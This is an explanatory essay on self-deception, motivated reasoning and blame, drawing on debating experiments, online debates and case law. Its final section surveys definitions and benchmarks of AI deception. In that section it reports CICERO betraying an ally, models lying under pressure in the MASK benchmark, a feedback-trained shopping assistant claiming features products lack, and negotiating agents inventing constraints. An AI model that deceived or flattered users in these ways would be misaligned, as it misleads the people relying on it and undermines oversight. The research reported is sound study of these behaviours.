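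Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare without research, and answered questions just before they spoke. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. A factual question for that motion was whether more than 35 per cent of British respondents in a 2018 survey had thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free travel zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

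At the start of the competitions, before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on each side gave more credence to facts that helped their case, and the gap between the sides was 7.2 percentage points. They also predicted whether their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which did not depend on their own skill. The gap in these predictions was 5.9 points. Before the debate, the side they were assigned had no clear effect on how they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

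Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not remove the gaps, and money did not clearly remove them either. At the two online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues varied the prize for an accurate answer between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize made no detectable difference to factual beliefs, and it reduced overconfidence in the debater's own side by an amount that could have been due to chance. In the survey experiments described earlier, payments of only a few cents shrank the gap between parties. The debaters were therefore probably not just showing loyalty to their side.

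The debaters need not have wanted to believe their case. Before the debate, 57 per cent of the arguments they could think of supported their own side. Someone who spends 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side will find more for that side, and will end up biased unless they allow for the one-sided search. They are like the woman whose supplier reported every 4 and only a fifth of the other numbers, except that they selected the evidence themselves. In the model, the mistake would be in the likelihood ratio, and there would be no motive term.

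Whether this error is honest depends on how debaters respond when they learn about it. Experienced judges at the online competitions predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap there was 7.8, so people in the debating world know that the effect exists. Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed less than half the effect on factual beliefs, as if they had partly learned to correct for it, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side received higher scores, which fits Trivers's hypothesis that believing one's own case helps persuade others.

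Little and Nunnari found a way to test whether having a side changes how people take in evidence. In the model, the logarithms of the likelihood ratios are added together, so an accurate agent who receives the same information should reach the same conclusion regardless of its order. A side drawn at random is not evidence about the question, so learning it early or late should make no difference.

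In one study, 1,500 Americans had to write arguments for or against real ballot propositions. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued for a proposition ended up 7.1 points more willing to vote for it than people who argued against it. Learning the side first widened this gap by another 4.7 points.

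The extra 4.7 points suggest that people read differently when they have a case to make. Participants' views drifted towards their own side as each new piece of information arrived, and this drift accounted for about half of the order effect. However, Little and Nunnari thought of this analysis only after seeing the data. The memory test they had planned in advance found no clear sign that people remembered convenient information better. Order can also matter for reasons unrelated to motives, since people understand a vague text better if they know beforehand what it is about.

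Neither study can show that a given debater's belief is biased. The gap of 7.2 points is only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the debaters' answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, an observer guessing a debater's side from one answer would be right about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the observer would need about 95 independent answers from the same person.

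### Where the motive does not appear

Little and Nunnari ran the same kind of test on party loyalty, with the opposite result. Another 1,500 participants read about six ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They saw either Democratic supporters and Republican opponents, or the reverse, along with a short argument for or against the proposition. An endorsement from their own party made them about 12 points more willing to vote for it. If loyalty had distorted how they read the argument, this effect should have been larger when they saw the endorsement before the argument. It was 0.8 points smaller, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded an increase of more than about 1 point.

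Participants rated an argument about 10 points higher if it agreed with the view they already had. Earlier researchers have often treated ratings like this as a sign of motivated reasoning, but anyone who trusts their own judgement will think less of arguments against it, even without a motive to.

This null result seems to conflict with Thaler's finding that people trust messages favouring their party. Little and Nunnari consider the possible explanation that their propositions were fairly neutral. Few people have strong feelings about how a neighbouring state elects its officials, whereas Thaler asked about guns, refugees and racial discrimination. If so, belonging to a party biases people only if they also care about the particular answer. Little and Nunnari themselves suggest that arguing matters more than partisanship, and tentatively that researchers should worry less about voters and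 more about politicians and activists, who argue for a living.

Other searches have also had mixed results. Thaler lists three studies in which people responded more to good news than to bad, and five that found no such difference. One of the best-known experiments on self-serving beliefs assigned people to opposite sides of a fictitious trial and found very large effects. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, an exact replication in 2019 found effects about half as large on average. The effects they found in their own study were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. They think this may be partly because journals prefer to publish striking results.

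*Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after new information with what Bayes' rule required. Analytic thinkers, as measured by a test of questions with tempting wrong answers, had beliefs closer to the rule than other people's, and the study found little evidence that they departed further from it in their party's favour. Some researchers have suspected that clever people are the most biased, because they are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe.

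Strong evidence can also overwhelm a motive. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a British survey that was under way when a video came out about Partygate, the scandal over parties in government buildings during the pandemic lockdowns. After the video, even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower. Onishi argues that partisans have little room for motivated reasoning when there is clear evidence of serious misconduct and of who was responsible.

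In the model, such a fall does not prove that supporters had no motive. A supporter might start with a credence of 50 per cent that the government behaved well, then see evidence that is 20 times as probable if it did not. Their credence should fall to about 5 per cent without a motive, but it falls to about 9 per cent with a motive term of ln 2. Both supporters would report a sharp drop in a survey, and the difference between them would be hard to detect. A motive of the same strength changes a belief far more when the evidence is weak, so researchers are most likely to find motivated errors where honest people could also disagree.

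### Testing one person

An experiment on a group compares people who had a motive with similar people who did not. The investigator has no such comparison, because there is only one suspected colleague, who always wanted to please the person waiting for the work. But the investigator can create a comparison by repeating the private question suggested earlier.

Suppose the colleague has 20 similar jobs to do. They give the client their estimates for ten of the jobs, chosen at random, and give the other ten estimates in confidence to someone with no interest in the answer. All ten of the client's dates turn out to be too early, but only five of the confidential ones do. If the listener made no difference and the 15 early dates fell at random among the 20 jobs, the chance of all ten of the client's dates being early would be less than 2 per cent. Poor judgement or a hopeful temperament would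 not explain the difference, because either would affect all 20 estimates.

This would be good evidence of a habit, but it would not show whether any one date was a motivated error. Half of the confidential estimates were also too early, so about half of the client's dates would probably have been too early even if the colleague had not cared what the client wanted to hear.

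## Should people be blamed for deception they are not aware of?

Suppose the investigator shows the colleague the 20 estimates. The colleague is appalled and had no idea that they gave the client earlier dates than they gave anyone else. The client lost money by relying on those dates and wants to know whether to blame the colleague. The dates were dishonest under the functional criterion, but the criterion alone doesn't determine how much blame, if any, the colleague deserves.

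LessWrong members argued about this in 2019, in the discussion beneath Davis's reply to Alexander on the word "lie".

### Blaming only those who know

Jessica Taylor argued that if people blame only conscious intent, the result is "rule by unconscious intent". Anyone who could conveniently forget things, or avoid looking at their own motives, could deceive others without being blamed. Self-knowledge would become a handicap, because anyone who did look at their motives would have to stop deceiving people or take the blame.

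If people are excused for deception they are unaware of, they might learn not to check whether they are deceiving others. But the rule could make unwitting deception more common even if nobody changed their behavior. For example, a firm might dismiss salespeople for deliberate lies but forgive those who believed their own exaggerations. If exaggeration sells, then after a few years most of the firm's best-paid staff will be sincere exaggerators, because it has dismissed the liars and the accurate salespeople have sold less.

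Blame can deter unconscious deception only if it affects motives that people can't see in themselves. Davis thinks it can, because motivated reasoning, unlike a simple mistake, responds to incentives, including blame. The experiments described earlier give this only partial support. Convenient addition errors disappeared once they no longer paid, but taking away a reward is not the same as adding a penalty. Larger prizes for accuracy also did not clearly make the debaters less biased.

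### How much less is still enough?

Wei Dai, another LessWrong member, replied that people can blame unconscious deception less than conscious deception without treating it as blameless. Taylor accepted this and narrowed her claim to communities that blame only conscious intent.

Reducing the blame for sincere deception can leave it profitable, depending on the size of the reduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false date earns the colleague 100 and the client finds out half the time. If the client then imposes a penalty of *P*, the deception earns 100 − *P*/2 on average, so it is unprofitable only when *P* is above 200. With a penalty of 300, knowing liars lose 50 on average. Sincere deception earns 100 if it is not penalized, and still earns 50 on average with a penalty of 100. A penalty of 250 is lighter than the liar's, but makes sincere deception lose 25 on average. Dai's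 correction therefore answers the incentive argument only if the reduced blame is still enough to make sincere deception unprofitable.

Dai argued that conscious deceivers deserve more blame than unaware ones because they can plan, which lets them tell bigger lies and maintain them for longer. Taylor agreed. Another reader added that planners can also disguise lies as innocent mistakes, so leniency towards apparent mistakes helps planners too.

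Dai also thought that conscious lies are harder to detect and therefore need heavier penalties. If the client discovered only a quarter of them, the penalty would have to exceed 400. Taylor disputed that conscious lies are harder to detect, since people who know they are lying often seem nervous or take longer to answer, while people who believe what they are saying feel safe. Trivers's hypothesis also predicts this. If the hypothesis is right, Dai's reasoning supports heavier penalties for self-deceivers.

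Dai and Taylor also disagreed about reform, though neither had data. Dai suggested that a diplomatic word in private might be enough for someone who was unaware of their motive, whereas a conscious liar has endorsed lying. Taylor answered that people who stop deceiving themselves will almost always start again, because it is hard not to lie to oneself, while a conscious liar can stop whenever that becomes convenient. If Taylor is right, blame will not change many self-deceivers, which weakens the case for deterrence. It does not weaken the case against rewarding them, because the client can give the next job to somebody else even if the colleague never changes.

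Finally, Dai pointed out that unconscious deception is hard to tell from an innocent mistake. Punishing it would mean punishing some innocent people and angering many others who weren't aware of any bad motive. Taylor called this irrelevant, because no system of justice can locate the boundary between conscious and unconscious deception. But Dai was worried about the boundary between motivated and honest errors, which Taylor's own proposal depends on drawing. The tests described earlier can show that a motive affected a group's answers or a person's habits, but they can rarely show that it caused a particular error.

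Someone arguing on Taylor's side denied wanting to shame anybody. They wanted people to establish exactly what had happened, including who had broken which rules, and then to forgive, because fear of punishment gives people a reason to extend a cover-up. A sympathetic reader doubted that the truth would come out, or that people would reconcile, without some threat of punishment.

### Is the presumption of good faith a public good?

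Two years before that thread, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had argued that people should be very reluctant to question each other's intentions. Hoffman's essay on bad intent was a reply to him. Soares thought that being able to expect good intentions from the people you talk to is an extremely valuable public good, and that each attack on someone's intentions damages it. The damage may be worthwhile when a community has a malicious member. But he believed that in small, high-trust communities almost everyone is almost always trying to do good by their own standards, so most such attacks are mistaken.

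Soares accepted that people with good intentions may still act in ways that raise their own status, and he did not claim that well-meaning people do little harm. He wanted critics to separate doubts about someone's judgement from doubts about whether that person is pursuing the common good, and to voice the second kind much less readily.

Hoffman asked why people would be so quick to suspect bad intent if it were really so rare. He argued that humans ought to be good at social judgements, so anyone who thinks this suspicion is excessive should explain why. A reader answered that being swindled can be ruinous, while wrongly suspecting an honest person has little downside, so it could make sense to suspect three times as many people as deserve it. Hoffman replied that in that case two false alarms for every true one would not show that people are too suspicious.

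This reply leaves out the harm that false alarms do to other people, which is what makes trust a *public* good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you lose 10 units by trusting a swindler and 1 by suspecting an honest person. If *p* is your credence that someone is a swindler, you do better to suspect them when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* is above 1/11. If each false alarm also does 4 units of harm to the rest of the community by reducing trust, suspicion is worthwhile overall only when 10*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or *p* is above 1/3. Between those values, suspicion protects you but harms the community. An instinct that evolved to protect individuals could therefore be well adapted and still do the damage Soares describes.

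But excessive trust also harms other people. Hoffman warned that a community that defends itself only when the evidence is unambiguous should expect more people to exploit it. If each undetected swindler causes others a further loss of 10, the threshold in the example falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Soares and Hoffman disagree partly about which of these harms is larger, and neither measured them.

Hoffman's main proposal was to base public standards of conduct on what a person ought to have been able to work out and acknowledge, rather than on what goes on in their mind. He thought this was necessary because self-deception is common, so many people who distort a discussion would pass any test of their sincerity. He advised critics to drop the phrase "bad faith" and say what the other person should have done but did not, such as making a reasonable effort to understand an objection. He also complained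 that a rule against alleging bad faith is one-sided, because critics have to choose their words with great care while the people they criticise do not.

A lawyer who had practised criminal law objected that whether a conversation is worth continuing depends on the other person's intentions, because someone who commits a fallacy unknowingly may welcome a correction, while someone who uses it knowingly will not. The lawyer recommended telling the other person why they seem to be arguing in bad faith and asking them to explain. This is good advice when the other person knows their own motives. If the client had tried this with the colleague over the fifth deadline, the colleague would have given a sincere but useless assurance.

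### Enemies and malefactors

In *Enemies vs Malefactors*, Soares, writing as So8res (2023), described two popular theories about the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and prominent supporter of the effective altruism movement. On one, Bankman-Fried had cynically used the movement to improve his reputation and enrich himself. On the other, he was trying to do good but had been reckless. Soares thought that reality often doesn't divide so neatly. He suggested that most people who exploit a community would not sound malicious even if you could read their minds. They tell themselves that what they are doing is fine, and may sincerely try to live by the community's values while drifting towards whatever it can give them.

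He concluded that communities should pay less attention to whether someone is malicious and more to whether they repeatedly cause harm, and should use their stronger defences against people who do, whether or not they are malicious. He proposed calling such people "malefactors" and keeping "enemy" for those with explicit ill intent. He admitted that he did not know how to follow this approach without also hurting a lot of innocent people.

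Soares says in both essays that malice is rare. In 2017 he used this mainly as a reason to protect trust, and in 2023 as a reason not to wait for evidence of malice before acting. The positions are compatible because people can act on a problem without alleging malice. If a treasurer keeps losing money, for example, a club can take the accounts away without saying anything about the treasurer's motives.

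A commenter gave an example in which motives did matter. A cyclist accepted a drink from a rider on another team, then threw the half-full bottle into a ditch. He had done other unsporting things, and his team nearly expelled him. But the person deciding his case was so astonished that he talked to the cyclist first. As far as the commenter could tell, the cyclist was very confused about the sport's unwritten rules. The team had to do something because of the pattern of harm, and the conversation helped it decide how to respond.

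Davis responded that the useful idea is more general than malice or even harm. The outcomes that a pattern of behaviour seems optimised to achieve, good or bad, are often what matters, and he pointed to his term "algorithmic intent". In his view, to say that someone has such an intent is to predict how their behaviour will respond if other people intervene.

Davis first wrote that such behaviour benefits the person who does it. A reader objected that adults who throw tantrums at work seldom gain anything, yet are hard to talk out of it. Davis agreed that the benefit was not essential, but suggested that people may give in to someone who predictably makes a fuss. He also suggested that the habit may have been useful in our evolutionary past, even if it isn't useful at work.

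A club could have two kinds of bad treasurer. One loses receipts at random, so the club is sometimes short and sometimes has money it can't explain. The other makes mistakes that always leave the treasurer better off. Both harm the club, and on Soares's advice it should protect itself from both. Davis's distinction helps it choose how. The disorganised treasurer may only need a box for receipts. But if the other's errors are optimised for money, they will reappear wherever the new system has a gap, so that treasurer should lose access to the money, even if both are equally sincere.

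### Charges that are hard to refute

Dai tested Taylor's position on Taylor herself. He pointed out the flaw in her argument, suggested that she might have had an unconscious motive for the error, and asked whether she really wanted people to say such things in public. She said she did, and that he was probably right in this case. She thought other people could treat such a remark like any other claim, and sometimes admit that they can't tell whether it is true.

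Few people take it so calmly. Another participant said he had once taken a friend aside during a heated discussion to ask whether the friend was rationalising. He thought this could help between people who trust each other, but objected to doing it in public. An accusation about motives can weaken someone's position in an argument even if it is false, and it favours the more charismatic speaker over the one who is right.

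Taylor agreed that "you're rationalizing" is not an argument unless it comes with evidence. She objected only to banning the subject, because people's states of mind help cause what they do, and a community that refuses to discuss them will be slow to recognise someone who keeps doing harm in a way that looks optimised.

The accused person's denial is weak evidence either way. People who have a motive without knowing it will deny it as sincerely as people who don't have it, so the likelihood ratio of the denial is close to 1. Accusers sometimes count an angry denial as a sign of guilt. If they would also have counted a calm denial or a confession as one, they have broken the rule that the possible outcomes of an observation cannot all move a credence in the same direction. An accuser can make the charge testable by saying in advance what would count against it. The colleague's accuser, for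 instance, could agree to withdraw the charge if the next ten dates are late as often as they are early.

True accusations can also mislead if people make them selectively. Suppose two political factions each have 100 members, 20 of whom have let a wish distort their public claims. A partisan who examines only the other faction may find all 20 and accuse them correctly. Anyone who hears only those accusations will conclude that one faction is much less honest than the other, just as the woman with the selective supplier concluded that fours were common.

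Davis concedes that talk of hidden motives will produce bitter accusations that are hard to refute, but he still refuses to judge a description by its social effects. In practice, he prefers words such as "motivated" or "distorted" to "lie" or "fraud" when intent is hard to establish. This caution seems wiser than his principle, because publishing an accusation is an action, and someone deciding whether to do it can reasonably consider the consequences.

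### The sincere seller in court

Taylor supported the incentive argument with an imaginary defendant who sold a customer a chemical that he said would cure a disease. The chemical didn't work, and the defendant had enough information to know that it wouldn't. He told the judge that it wasn't fraud because he wasn't conscious of that at the time. Taylor thought no court that even pretended to do justice would accept this defense.

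The English case Derry v Peek (1889) suggests that people should not be blamed for deception they are not aware of. The directors of a tramway company stated in a prospectus that it had the right to use steam power. In fact the company needed official consent, which the directors assumed it would get, but for the most part it did not. An investor sued them for deceit and lost in the House of Lords because they had honestly believed what they wrote. A false statement is deceit only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. Sincere belief is a defence even if the speaker was careless in forming it.

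The seller would have the same defence if the judge believed him, which is unlikely if the seller had the facts in front of him. Lord Herschell, one of the judges in Derry v Peek, also said that a man who shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely avoided inquiring into them, would have no honest belief to rely on.

A seller who defeats a claim of deceit could still be liable on other grounds. One of Taylor's readers, who had been to law school, found that fraud in the United States usually requires knowledge or reckless indifference to the truth. But some American courts allow people to sue over careless false statements, and New York can prosecute some kinds of securities fraud without proving intent. So Taylor was wrong if she meant that sincerity is no defence to fraud, though a sincere seller may still have to pay, as she said.

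The lawyer who commented on Hoffman's essay recommended a finer scale from the Model Penal Code, an American model statute that ranks four guilty states of mind. The table applies this scale to sellers of a useless cure whose customers go without proper treatment.

| State of mind | What it requires | The seller |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Harm is the person's conscious goal | Wants the customers to stay ill |
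| Knowledge | The person is aware that harm is almost certain | Wants only the money, but knows they will stay ill |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspects that the cure is useless and sells it anyway |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of a risk they should have known about | Never notices results that should have worried any seller |

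A seller who has fully deceived himself belongs in the bottom row, where the blame is lightest. This fits Dai's view that unconscious deception deserves some blame, but less than conscious deception. However, the Code ranks people by what they were aware of, while the functional criterion depends on what explains their error. A seller who misreads a trial in favour of his product may be no more negligent than one who misreads it against his product, but only the first has made a kind of mistake we should expect him to repeat whenever it benefits him.

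Hoffman suggested that courts in effect ask whether a reasonable person acting in good faith could have made the same mistake, rather than looking into anyone's mind. The lawyer replied that this is right for civil cases but not for criminal ones, where prosecutors must prove the state of mind that the crime requires. Someone who shoots a friend with a gun they believed was unloaded is not guilty of murder just because a reasonable person would have checked, though they may be guilty of a lesser crime.

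Judges have partly closed the loophole that worried Taylor through the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it. In *The Phantom Agent*, legal scholars Gervais and Nay cite the Code's version of this rule, under which a person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe that it is not. A seller who suspects what a laboratory report contains and leaves it unread therefore counts as knowing. But a seller who has talked himself into complete confidence does not, so the exception favours thorough self-deception over partial self-deception. A prosecutor might still ask about the weeks before he became so confident, when he may have been well aware of the risk.

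### An advertisement that nobody meant

In 2020, Davis imagined a version of the seller's defence involving even less human awareness. A company advertises a product to disinfect wolf bites, but it gives a customer cancer instead, and the customer sues for fraud. The company's AI lawyer replies that the company chose the advertisement by filtering a language model's output for the version that most increased sales, so no human consciously intended to deceive. Davis hoped the court would not be persuaded.

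Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is best understood "functionally", meaning that courts use the concept to decide who is bound by an agreement, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk. This is different from asking what goal explains someone's behaviour. In the American case of Lucy v. Zehmer, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or adding together what several employees knew.

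On this approach, the court doesn't have to decide whether the software intended anything. It can attribute the advertisement to the company that used the software, just as an employer is generally liable for misrepresentations that an agent makes within the scope of their authority. To show that the problem is real, Gervais and Nay report 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between pairs of AI agents. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them. The evidence is preliminary because an AI coding tool designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human supervision. Human negotiators also bluff about their budgets, and experienced opponents allow for it.

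Courts infer intent from conduct, but a judge who infers from a man's conduct that he knew the gun was loaded is still trying to find out what he knew. This qualifies Gervais and Nay's general claim that intent was never simply a report on inner mental states. They keep the distinction between knowledge and the evidence for it when they discuss criminal law. They reject punishing the software and ask instead whether the people who released it were aware of a serious risk and ignored it. They argue that companies will find it harder to claim ignorance as evidence accumulates about how such systems behave, and that a company that could have tested its system but chose not to may be wilfully blind.

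The company in Davis's example may lose its case even without a new theory. The tramway directors escaped liability because they believed what they had written. A company that chooses its claims only by how well they sell may have no belief about whether they are true, and in 1889 not caring whether a statement was true was already enough for deceit. If its managers sincerely thought that the product worked and only let the software choose the wording, they are much more like the directors.

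The colleague believed the dates they gave, so they also have the directors' excuse for the ten early ones. They can't use it in the same way again, because they have now seen from the investigator's results that their sincere estimates run early when the client is listening. They may still be unable to notice their wish to please, but they can look up how late the last ten jobs were and add that to the next date. If they decide not to, the client can blame them for that decision without knowing anything about their unconscious motives.

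## How is the criterion applied to AI systems?

Suppose the colleague lets a chatbot write to the client about the next job, and the chatbot promises the work by Friday. If the client asks whether it meant to mislead them, it may apologise or insist that it was sincere, but neither reply is much evidence either way. The chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that learns to predict the next word in huge collections of human text. Developers usually train these models further on people's ratings of their answers. A reply about the chatbot's motives is therefore the kind of text that its training favoured, just as the promise was.

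Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all, so we can't determine whether a chatbot was dishonest by checking what it believed. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, expects this dispute to last. Even if we agreed that a system had mental states, we would struggle to identify them, because we can't draw on introspection or on thousands of years of experience with such systems, as we can with people. Human intentions don't always settle the question either, because a language model can invent a slander about a real person without its makers or users wanting to deceive anyone.

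Some researchers have therefore defined deception by how a system behaves and what its behaviour achieves.

### Three definitions

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it regularly causes false beliefs in others as a way of getting some result other than the truth. It is enough that the false beliefs form a pattern explained by something the system's training rewarded, even if the system does not literally have beliefs or goals.

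One example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta wanted CICERO to be largely honest and trained it on a selection of truthful messages. Yet in one game, playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend them there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO had made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England, so the attack was not a later change of plan.

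This definition is close to the functional criterion, but it covers only what a system tells others. Park and colleagues also apply it to models that repeat common myths, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. The model has learned to imitate text, which is a goal other than truth, but the myth's falsehood doesn't help it imitate. If people had written the truth about knuckles more often, the model would have learned to repeat the truth instead. The false belief is a by-product, like Beth's belief about her father, and calling it deception seems too harsh.

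*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2023) keeps belief and intention in the definition of deception but infers both from behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this account and applies it to simple games. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy, meaning it would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were certain anyway. It deceives another agent if it intentionally causes that agent's decision and that agent has a false belief that the deceiver does not share.

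In one game, the first player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. It can defend or retreat. The second player sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak opponent. The first player gains 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. A weak player that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked, and gains only 1, while one that defends gains 2. So the first player always defends, and the second doesn't attack. If the second player were certain not to attack whatever the first did, a weak player would retreat and gain 3. A weak player therefore defends with the intention of avoiding an attack.

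The second player acts as though its weak opponent were strong, so the weak player has deceived it under this definition. But the second player started with a credence of 0.9 that its opponent was strong, and seeing it defend doesn't change that, because both types defend. On Fallis and Lewis's account, the signal misleads nobody, because the weak player has hidden the truth without making the second player's beliefs less accurate.

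Defining intention by behaviour lets a computer check for it. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible state of a small game to see whether a policy deceives, and used it to block deceptive policies during training. In both games they tried, the player still learned the best honest policy. They warn that checking every state may be impossible in larger problems. Under this definition, people who believe their own falsehoods, including the colleague, also do not count as deceptive.

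Tarsney defines a statement from an AI system as deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. The definition doesn't refer to the system's beliefs, intentions or goals. Tarsney chose conditions that researchers could approximately create, so that they could find out by experiment what people would believe. The definition covers misleading truths, such as a politician's remark that "some people" may pay more tax under a plan that will raise everyone's taxes.

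Tarsney's standard also covers honest errors. A chatbot that says 57 is prime, and drops the claim when corrected, has led its user away from what the user would believe after checking. The standard is meant for regulating AI systems, and a voter who believes a falsehood is no better off because the error was accidental. The functional criterion, however, separates honest errors from dishonesty because the distinction helps predict what the system will do next. Tarsney concedes something similar in a footnote, suggesting that a system that intends to deceive may mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not.

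The definitions also differ on well-meant concealment. Suppose a system hides evidence of a vaccine's side effects because readers would overreact to it, and they correctly conclude that the vaccine is safe. If the system's only goal was to make their beliefs accurate, Park and colleagues' definition gives no clear reason to call this deceptive. The system resembles a doctor who tells an anxious patient that there is no risk. Tarsney rejects such paternalism in AI systems because it would in effect let their developers or regulators decide what everyone else should believe.

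Later writers have not settled on one approach. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, requires at least that a system can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals, then compares systems on five dimensions, including how skilfully they deceive and how inclined they are to do so. The survey *AI Deception* (2025), which shares its main title with Park and colleagues' earlier paper, requires the false beliefs to benefit the system, much as biologists require a signal to benefit its sender. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that accounts based on intention can't deal with manipulation that emerges without anyone intending it. By contrast, Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, defines strategic deception using a broadened version of states such as belief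 and desire.

### Asking once under pressure and once without it

An investigator could compare the date the colleague gave the client with the date they gave a disinterested listener. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with language models in *The MASK Benchmark*. They wrote about 1,500 prompts that pressured a model to say something false, and also asked the model about the same facts in neutral terms.

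*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of prompts. Some give the model a role in which a well-known fact is inconvenient. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, confirm a falsehood it has already told, or write disinformation. The sixth kind gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else.

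Ren and colleagues usually asked a model a neutral question three times to find out what it believed. If the question had only two possible answers, they added two indirect questions. They counted a lie when the model's answer under pressure contradicted a consistent neutral answer, but not when the model avoided the question or had no consistent answer. Another language model sorted the replies, and it agreed with human labels in 86.4 per cent of 150 test cases.

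| Developer | Share of prompts on which each model lied |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 33.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Meta | 28.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| OpenAI | 43.5% (GPT-4.5 Preview), 44.5% (GPT-4o), 48.6% (o3-mini) |
| Google | 48.4% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | 42.9% (R1), 53.5% (V3) |
| xAI | 63.0% (Grok 2) |

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and companies have since replaced most of those in the table. The study's main contribution is to separate honesty from knowledge. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to answer more accurately when asked neutrally (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

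The scoring could explain part of the second result. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 50 facts in 100 and a large one about 90, and each lies about half of what it believes. The small model's lie rate is 25 per cent and the large one's is 45 per cent, only because the large one has more beliefs. Larger models did give consistent answers more often. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem in another analysis by calculating the lie rate only over facts on which a model has a belief.

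The benchmark is meant to measure lying in the narrow sense, but it doesn't test for intent to deceive. Ren and colleagues say they built the intent into the situations. That assumption is reasonable when a model gives a customer false information, but less so when a model writes disinformation at a user's request, because the user knows it is false. Other people may later believe it, but the model is then more like the user's ghostwriter than a liar.

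Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its earlier answer had been honest, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. The researchers take this to show that models are aware of having lied. A safer conclusion is that a model's report about itself can be useful evidence when someone has checked it against another measure.

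### A shopping assistant that learns to please

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models as shopping assistants to study indifference to truth, which Frankfurt called bullshit. A shopper wants a particular feature, such as 5G on a phone, but can see only the prices. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks the feature, or doesn't cover the feature.

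They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Here, the training rewarded immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
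| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures show that the assistant's claims were much weaker evidence after training. The comparison excludes cases where the assistant had no information. Before training, the assistant was about 7.4 times (87.5/11.8) as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when it did not, so a shopper who began at even odds should have become 88 per cent confident on hearing the claim. After training, the likelihood ratio was only 1.4, and the shopper should have become 59 per cent confident. Meanwhile, more than 80 per cent of the retrained model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction.

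The evaluators were presumably pleased because they believed the claims, and would not have been pleased if they had known that the phone lacked 5G. If so, training favoured false claims because they misled people, just as the client's thanks favoured the colleague's hopeful dates. This case fits the functional criterion better than a model that repeats a myth about knuckles. Further training of any kind may change how a model answers, so comparing the model with a second copy, trained for as long on ratings from shoppers who had already used the product, would better isolate the effect of the evaluators' ratings.

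Changing the incentives had a similar effect without retraining. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each made unsupported claims in about 26 per cent more of their responses.

To measure indifference directly, Liang and colleagues created a *Bullshit Index*:

BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between how probable a model considers each statement and whether it asserts that statement. They estimated the first quantity from the probability that the model gave to an answer in a multiple-choice test. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its own estimates.

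In a hypothetical example, a model gives 50 statements a probability of 0.9 and another 50 a probability of 0.1. If it asserts only the first 50, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts 45 from each group, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. If it asserts only the 50 it considers improbable, *r* is −1 and the index is 0 again, because a liar who reverses everything still tracks the truth. Liang and colleagues therefore also look at the sign of *r* to tell a consistent liar from a sincere speaker.

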